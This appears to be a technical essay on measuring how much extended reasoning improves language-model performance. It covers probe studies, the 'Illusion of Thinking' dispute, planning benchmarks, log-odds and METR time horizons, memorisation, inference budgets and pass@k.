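The clearest result comes from a task called Parity, in which the model decides whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models counted through the sequence in writing. When Qwen3-32B had one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than a guess. After the model counted the last digit, the probability was 0.94. For the smaller model, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.97. The last digit was visible in the prompt from the start, but neither model seems to have taken it into account before reaching it.

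The other predictions also quickly became less accurate. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's five most likely more than half the time for the next two tokens, but generally less often for tokens further ahead. The probe could predict the length of the reasoning on Parity, where that length follows directly from the length of the sequence. It did poorly on a task that involved finding a path between two points, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path.

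Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead, but their Parity result shows only that the models don't compute results ahead of the text. A model that is counting digits already has a complete plan for the remaining steps and lacks only the total. The probes could predict upcoming tokens further ahead on Parity than on most tasks, because the reasoning follows a regular pattern. The probes may also have missed some information, since each used the activations of a single token, and Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes had performed near chance.

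On questions about everyday or academic knowledge, Xu and colleagues' probes could partly predict the answer from the first few tokens, much as Boppana and colleagues found. On almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave without reasoning, but they were still useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. With a strict confidence threshold, Qwen3-32B could skip it on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but on none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

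### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that extended reasoning breaks down on puzzles above a certain size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its underlying network but lacks the reasoning training. They used a version of Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, and a puzzle in which two sets of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Each model made 25 attempts of up to 64,000 tokens at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

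On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

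The result for small puzzles doesn't show that a model can plan without writing. The answer to a five-disk Hanoi puzzle is a list of 31 moves, and a model can use each move it writes to work out the next. The prompt also let models write out other working. A(0) therefore means something different here than it does when the answer is a single number.

Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. One objection was that long solutions don't fit in the reply. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for 12 disks, or perhaps 13. But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing a case where a model stopped to keep its answer short.

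Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is strong evidence against Lawsen's explanation that models stop to save space, because a model that did so would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves.

Lawsen's other main objection was plainly right. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the models had been given zero for not solving these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them too. They added that their models mostly failed with three or more pairs, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

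In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. Using only solvable versions of River Crossing, they found that the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The model can repeat a simple routine with the larger boat, but few sequences of moves work with the smaller one. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the formula pᵗ can't predict accuracy from length alone.

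On the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so no single reply had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

Newer models do better on Tower of Hanoi problems. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of theirs, and they present this as evidence against the Apple paper by Shojaee and colleagues. This average covers several puzzle sizes, so it doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall. The collapse Shojaee and colleagues measured at seven or eight disks was real for the models they tested, but it was not a fixed limit on what extended reasoning can do.

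### Finding a plan and carrying it out

A model that makes a wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi may have no method, or it may have one and have made a mistake in following it. Shojaee and colleagues tried to tell these apart by putting the solution method in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on the less familiar checkers puzzle, which suggests that finding the method was not the obstacle.

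Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. This suggests that the models knew the method, and that most of their failures when asked to list every move came from carrying it out. It isn't evidence that they could find a plan for an unfamiliar problem, because Lawsen ran only a few trials and the method is in many textbooks.

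Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps of a known plan a model can carry out in a single reply. They used the same dictionary task but gave the model many words at once, and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words, but the limits were far higher when models could reason first.

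| Model, with reasoning | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

These figures probably overstate how many dependent steps the models could manage. A network can add numbers in any order and partly in parallel, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position after the previous move.

The limit of six makes quick answers nearly useless for testing long plans by their result. If a model has to give the outcome of 50 steps without writing them out, it will usually be wrong even if it knows which steps to take. A large reasoning gap on such a test shows that the model needs to write to carry out a plan, but not whether it also needs to write to find one.

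### From PlanBench to competition problems

When PlanBench appeared, the best models fell well short on it. Two years later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models but was still far from saturating the test. La Malfa and colleagues have since measured scores of 97% to 99% for Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench tasks, so the test is saturated for that model.

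PlanBench's problems are also small. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, and the shortest solutions have at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated new problems with up to 477 blocks, some requiring more than 1,000 steps. They created 45 problems in each of eight areas, such as transport, lifts and Sokoban, and checked every plan with a validation program. They also made disguised versions by replacing every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. The language models had no tools. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planning programs with 30 minutes per problem.

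| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 planning competition, but its lead came from a few areas. It solved 44 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. It solved only 16 problems about planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. The conventional planners also needed far less computing power, often finishing within seconds on one processor core.

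Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. If a model had the same accuracy on every step and never corrected an error, it would need 99.96% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of completing 1,729 steps. However, some types of problem allow repetitive plans, so a long plan may not involve many difficult choices.

Corrêa and colleagues found that in four of the eight areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure, so it may have been recalling similar problems from training. If recognition explained its success, disguising the puzzles should have lowered its score more in the other four areas. But it solved seven fewer in each group, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the puzzles and from 141 to 134 where it didn't.

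These totals measure planning with reasoning available and don't measure the reasoning gap. GPT-5 has a reasoning mode and GPT-4.1 doesn't, but they also differ in other ways, so the rise from 20 to 205 can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

A result from La Malfa and colleagues may show the effect of reasoning more directly. On the four PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. If GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning off, the default for GPT-5.1, its 28% is closer to a no-reasoning baseline than to a measure of how well it can plan. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into a formal planning language, with some automated revision, and used a conventional planner to search for the solution. With this setup, it scored 90% on one task and 100% on the other three. GPT-5.4 could evidently understand the problems, so most of its failures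 must have come from finding the plans or writing them out correctly.

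## Expressing the gap in points, log-odds and human time

Which model gains more from extended reasoning can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose reasoning raises Model X's accuracy on a test from 50% to 90%, and Model Y's from 80% to 98%. X gains more percentage points (40 versus 18), but Y eliminates a larger share of its errors (90% versus 80%).

### Percentage points and log-odds

The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers for every wrong one, or p/(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p. X's odds rise from 1 to 9, and Y's from 4 to 49. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

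logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

Log-odds are 0 at 50% accuracy, 2.20 at 90% and −2.20 at 10%. The gap in log-odds is logit(A(B)) − logit(A(0)), which is 2.20 for X and 2.51 for Y, so Y has the larger gap on this scale.

Percentage points count every extra correct answer equally, wherever the model started. That suits a buyer, who gets 40 more correct answers per hundred questions from X and 18 more from Y. Log-odds suit comparisons of ability, if a model's log-odds of solving a question are assumed to equal its ability minus the question's difficulty. If reasoning then raises ability by 2.20, a 50% chance of solving a question becomes 90%, a 90% chance becomes 98.8%, and a 1% chance becomes 8.3%. Log-odds therefore reduce the distortion that saturated and very hard tests cause in points.

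The assumption applies to single questions, but evaluators often know only a model's accuracy on a whole test. Suppose a model has log-odds of 3 on half the questions and −3 on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If reasoning adds 2 to the log-odds on every question, overall accuracy rises to 63%, which is an increase of only 0.54 in log-odds. The more the questions vary in difficulty, the more the overall figure understates the change on each one.

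Near 100%, log-odds also depend heavily on a few errors. In the AIME results described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 290 correct answers out of 300 at low effort to 299 at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 259 at medium effort to 290 at high. Sonnet's gain was larger in points (10.3 against 3.0) but smaller in log-odds (1.52 against 2.33). Two more errors at high effort would have cut Sol's log-odds gain to 1.23, and no errors would have made it infinite.

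Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. On Greenblatt's 907 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of 45.4 points, or 2.46 in log-odds. If the key were wrong on 2% of problems, and 2% of the model's correct answers were therefore marked wrong in both conditions, the true gap would be 46.3 points (2% larger), or 2.66 in log-odds (8% larger).

### How a time horizon works

A gap of 2.46 in log-odds is hard to picture. A time horizon instead expresses a model's ability in human working time. It is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, developed the method and applies it mainly to software tasks.

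METR starts by timing people, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They report that people typically made about four attempts at each task, but that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

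The AI agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark to represent human performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for RE-Bench, a group of research tasks.

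Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

logit(p) = β( ln h − ln t ),

where t is the task's human time, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β are numbers that METR chooses to fit the results. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by the same amount. When t equals h, the log-odds are 0 and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

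Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four tasks, with these results:

| Human time | Successes, of 10 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 9 | 90.8% |
| 8 minutes | 7 | 70.5% |
| 32 minutes | 4 | 36.5% |
| 128 minutes | 1 | 12.2% |

The curve that makes these results most probable is

logit(p) = 3.006 − 0.712 log₂(t),

with t in minutes. It reaches 0 when log₂(t) is 4.22, which gives a 50% horizon of 18.7 minutes. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.386, which gives an 80% horizon of 4.8 minutes.

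Now suppose that these were quick answers, and that with reasoning the model has a 50% horizon of 75 minutes on the same tasks. Reasoning has lengthened the horizon by a factor of four, or two doublings. If both curves have the same slope, reasoning adds about 1.42 to the log-odds of success on every task. But if the curve with reasoning is flatter, with log-odds falling by only 0.5 per doubling of task length, the model's 80% horizon with reasoning is 11 minutes. The gap is then a factor of 4 at 50% success but only 2.3 at 80%, so an evaluator has to state the success rate along with the gap.

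### METR's horizons with reasoning

METR's agents can write, use tools and correct themselves over many steps, so their time horizons measure extended work rather than quick answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's latest update. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

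These gains are clearest on tasks whose results software can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also added more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

Horizons this long are hard to measure precisely. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that even below that limit, the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones.

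The shape of the curve also affects the result. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

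Human times add further uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

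If both horizons came from the same tasks, the ratio between them would similarly be unaffected by an error that scaled every human time equally. For example, if every human time were twice as long as it should be, both horizons would double, but their ratio would stay the same.

METR also warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't imply even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to a project, who take longer than someone who already knows it, and the tasks are better specified than most paid work.

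Doublings may not represent equal improvements either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, using a method related to how educational tests are scored. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so over that range human time was a poor guide to how hard a task was for a model. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes more generally that models can struggle with simple spatial reasoning, yet quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

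Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability in log-odds and rescaled it to match METR's chart. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. METR's figures may therefore be a better guide to a model's ability in log-odds than to how long the tasks it can do take humans.

### A horizon for quick answers in mathematics

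Greenblatt applied the same method to quick answers in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. He wanted a unit for comparing gains across models with different starting scores. About 600 of his 907 problems come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition. About 250 come from Hungarian high-school competitions, and about 40 from HMMT, a harder high-school tournament.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical AIME qualifier, using up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, because nobody had timed people on these problems. He then had the model answer the problems immediately, with each problem stated five times. It solved about half of those with estimated times of three to four minutes, so its quick-answer horizon is roughly that long. In this range, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs but miscounted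 the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

Repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, in models that could benefit from it, so Opus 4.5's horizon without repeats would be between two and three minutes.

The minutes are uncertain because they come from a model. If Opus 4.5's estimates were double the time students need, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. It would be worse if the estimates reflected how hard the problems are for the model. Accuracy would then fall steadily as estimated time rose, even if the estimates had little to do with human time. Timing students on a sample of the problems would test for both errors. Greenblatt thinks the estimates are probably not very meaningful below half a minute, and he left out three weak models because too few problems were that short.

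*BRIDGE* (2026) describes another way to avoid timing people on every new test. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' results, calibrates these estimates to known human times, and uses them to predict how long people would take on other tasks. Anyone using these predictions to measure the reasoning gap would need to check whether the models were reasoning when they produced those results, since questions that are hard to answer immediately may be easy with reasoning.

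The 907 problems can't be used to estimate a good horizon for extended reasoning, because Opus 4.5 fails too few of them to show where its success rate would drop to 50%. With reasoning, it solved over 90% of the set, including 97.6% of the problems it had rated 3 or lower on a ten-point difficulty scale.

### Memorised answers

Greenblatt assembled this set because Opus 4.5 appeared to have memorised the older ones. Without written reasoning, the model got 80% to 90% right on the MATH dataset and on past papers from the AIME and its qualifying contests, the AMC. Its accuracy was also unrelated to the problems' estimated difficulty, which suggests memorisation because a model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems.

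On the 907 problems, the accuracy of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 varied smoothly with estimated difficulty and solving time. Opus 4.5 rated the difficulty of both the old and new problems, so poor ratings are unlikely to explain why the old ones showed no such relationship.

This check can miss partial memorisation. If a model had memorised a random tenth of the problems, its accuracy would be higher at every difficulty but would still fall as the problems got harder. The HMMT problems give some further reassurance, because they appeared after the model's training data ended. Greenblatt saw no large differences in accuracy between the sources at a given difficulty, though a comparison with only about 40 new problems could miss a modest effect.

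Memorisation shrinks the measured gap because the model gets the memorised problems right with or without reasoning. Let m be the share of problems that it has memorised, and let A(0) and A(B) be its accuracy on the rest. The measured gap is then

[ m + (1 − m)A(B) ] − [ m + (1 − m)A(0) ] = (1 − m)( A(B) − A(0) ).

Suppose a model scores 45% on new problems when it answers immediately and 91% when it reasons first, a gap of 46 points. On a test where it has memorised 70% of the answers, it would score 83.5% and 97.3%. The gap would shrink to 13.8 points, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model hardly needs to write out its reasoning. The gap in log-odds would shrink less, from 2.51 to 1.96.

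Memorisation can also make a horizon impossible to calculate. If a model gets 80% to 90% of problems right regardless of how long they take people, its curve never falls to 50%.

Another check is to leave out public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's own set. When METR did this, the 50% horizons of most models changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a few optimisation tasks, a type of work that Opus 4.6 generally does especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

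### Comparing horizons from different tasks

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that METR's original horizon for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes. This is about 80 times the 3.5 minutes in the middle of Greenblatt's range, or more than six doublings, but the effect of reasoning on this ratio can't be separated from the other differences between the two measurements. METR used software tasks and mostly timed professionals, while Greenblatt used competition mathematics and a model's guesses about how long students would take. METR's agent could also run programs and learn from their output, which would help it even if its reasoning were no better.

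Changing the tasks alone can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. When METR expanded its set of software tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). Measured as a ratio of horizons, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 therefore shrank by more than a quarter. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

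Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on a different capability index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

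Comparing time horizons also requires the same success rate and reasoning budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a cybersecurity horizon at 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That horizon can't be compared with a 50% horizon under another limit, even for the same model and tasks.

To express the reasoning gap in human time, an evaluator would have to run one model on one set of tasks, with and without reasoning, and use the same human times for both curves. The tasks would need answers short enough to give immediately. For Opus 4.5 in mathematics, they would have to range from problems that take a student under a minute to problems that the model fails half the time even with reasoning.

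## What larger budgets and repeated attempts bring out

An evaluator who measures accuracy with extended reasoning chooses the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. The model might solve more problems with a larger budget, better tools or more attempts, so the measured accuracy is normally a lower bound on what it can do. Evaluators call the shortfall an elicitation gap. Suppose a model scores 45% with quick answers, 60% with reasoning under tight limits and 80% with reasoning under generous ones. An evaluator who used only the tight limits would measure a reasoning gap of 15 points and miss another 20.

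The token limit can almost entirely determine whether a model succeeds. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a model that passed 1 of 48 runs when it could write up to 115,000 tokens and 32 of 62 when it could write up to 230,000. The model also passed all four further runs in which the prompt stated the 115,000-token limit but the software enforced the 230,000-token one. As with Qwen3-14B earlier, the stated limit mattered much less than the enforced one.

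Time limits have similar effects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts caused more than half of the failures on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4's scores had differed by 20 points between harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands. The difference disappeared with more time, so it came mostly from one harness being slower. By contrast, *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that on a test of sorting records into folders, each harness changed scores by less than a point on average, while models differed by about 27 points.

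### Seven benchmarks at up to 100 million tokens

The broadest study of these limits is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. It also includes AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. These budgets count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, so they aren't comparable with the reasoning budgets in earlier sections.

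When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if another model judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

McFadyen and colleagues estimated the budget that published evaluations typically use for each of the five main benchmarks and measured how much accuracy rose with larger budgets. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench grades medical advice against doctors' criteria.

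| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The paper doesn't define the ± figures. Whether they are standard deviations or standard errors, the top two rows imply that some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems.

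The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is tiny partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured it from the top of the range of published budgets, which runs from about 473,000 tokens to 16 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator at the low end of the range would therefore miss much more than 0.3 points. Readers often can't tell what budget an evaluator used, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

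### Cumulative success curves and plateaus

To see how success depends on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues recorded κᵢ, the number of tokens that run i had used when it first submitted a correct answer. For tasks marked right or wrong, the cumulative success curve is the share of the N runs that had succeeded by t tokens:

S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. The other two runs would have needed more than 10 million tokens, if they could have succeeded at all. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) therefore treats such runs as incomplete observations rather than failures.

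A cumulative curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The curve therefore can't show the harm from extra reasoning that forced answering can reveal. In runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

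Their test for a plateau compares the largest budget tested, T, with half of it:

g = [ S(T) − S(T/2) ] / log₁₀ 2.

The current rate of improvement, g, is measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1, which means the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. This threshold is very small for the amount of data. With 100 questions and five runs of each, two late successes are enough for a curve to count as rising, and with FrontierMath's 12 problems, one is enough.

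By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. They gained an average of 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, and at that rate a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. All ten models that AISI had tested on its capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string, were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

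A flat curve doesn't show why progress stopped. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it apparently could not get further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Models can also get stuck repeating themselves. Without feedback, this ended at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so a larger budget could not have helped those runs.

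Other agents have stopped even earlier. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes agents given 5 million tokens to build cheap programs for processing large datasets. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent itself declared the task complete. One agent mistook a dataset of millions of items for one of 49, answered those 49 and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. When the researchers removed the cut-off for runs that used up their budget, some agents improved substantially, but most programs still did worse than the model that built them.

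A larger budget doesn't help every model, even on the same kind of task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with spending. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model's success on Cybench hardly changed with a much larger budget.

### Why long tasks suffer most from a fixed budget

AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person takes to do it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and one that takes a person a week takes billions.

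A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens the measured time horizon. AISI estimates that the leading models' 80% cybersecurity horizon is roughly 2 hours at the 2.5-million-token limit mentioned earlier and about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. Budget also affects the apparent speed of progress, since the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. These are fitted estimates, and tasks that take humans the same amount of time can require quite different numbers of tokens.

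### What newer models gain

A higher score at a large budget can mean that a model solves tasks it never solved before, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. They measure reliability and efficiency only on those tasks.

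Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks analyzed, which exclude The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 points on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on Terminal-Bench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, rising 22 points on the capture-the-flag tasks and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both measures rose most on FrontierMath, by over 60 points each, but this is weak evidence because it comes from 12 public problems that newer models may have seen in training.

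Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve capture-the-flag tasks, and about two-thirds as many on Terminal-Bench, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which could hide an efficiency gain, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers kept only tasks that every model could solve. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that reach and reliability accounted for most of the progress, and their estimates support this. Despite the average improvement, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

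### Telling the model whether it is right

In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the software reported whether each submission was correct and ended the run after a correct one. In the other half, it reported only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first submissions were correct in each condition. Further submissions added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 with it.

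The 25.2 points measure the model combined with an answer key. Each "wrong" rules out an answer, and the run stops at a correct one, so the model doesn't have to identify it. On a four-option question, guessing without repeating an answer would succeed by the fourth attempt. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but feedback still helps a model work through a short list of plausible answers. A score obtained this way can exceed what the model could achieve unaided, so it is no longer a lower bound on unaided performance.

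Even the 9.3 points overstate what a user would get, because a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, and the model never had to choose one as its final answer.

Giving a model feedback is realistic when the task itself supplies it. An attacker finds out whether a break-in worked, and a programmer can run tests, but a patient asking for medical advice has no such check. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports that with 5,000 tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 73.3% of 15 hard programming tasks by reasoning alone and 93.3% when it could revise its code in response to feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it. The difference may be modest because the agents could already run code themselves.

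### Success in any of k attempts

Instead of letting one run continue, an evaluator can start several independent ones. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the standard estimate, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits to Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

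where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 5,

pass@5 = 1 − C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

Treating the observed 20% as the model's exact chance of success would give 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, but this method underestimates the true figure on average.

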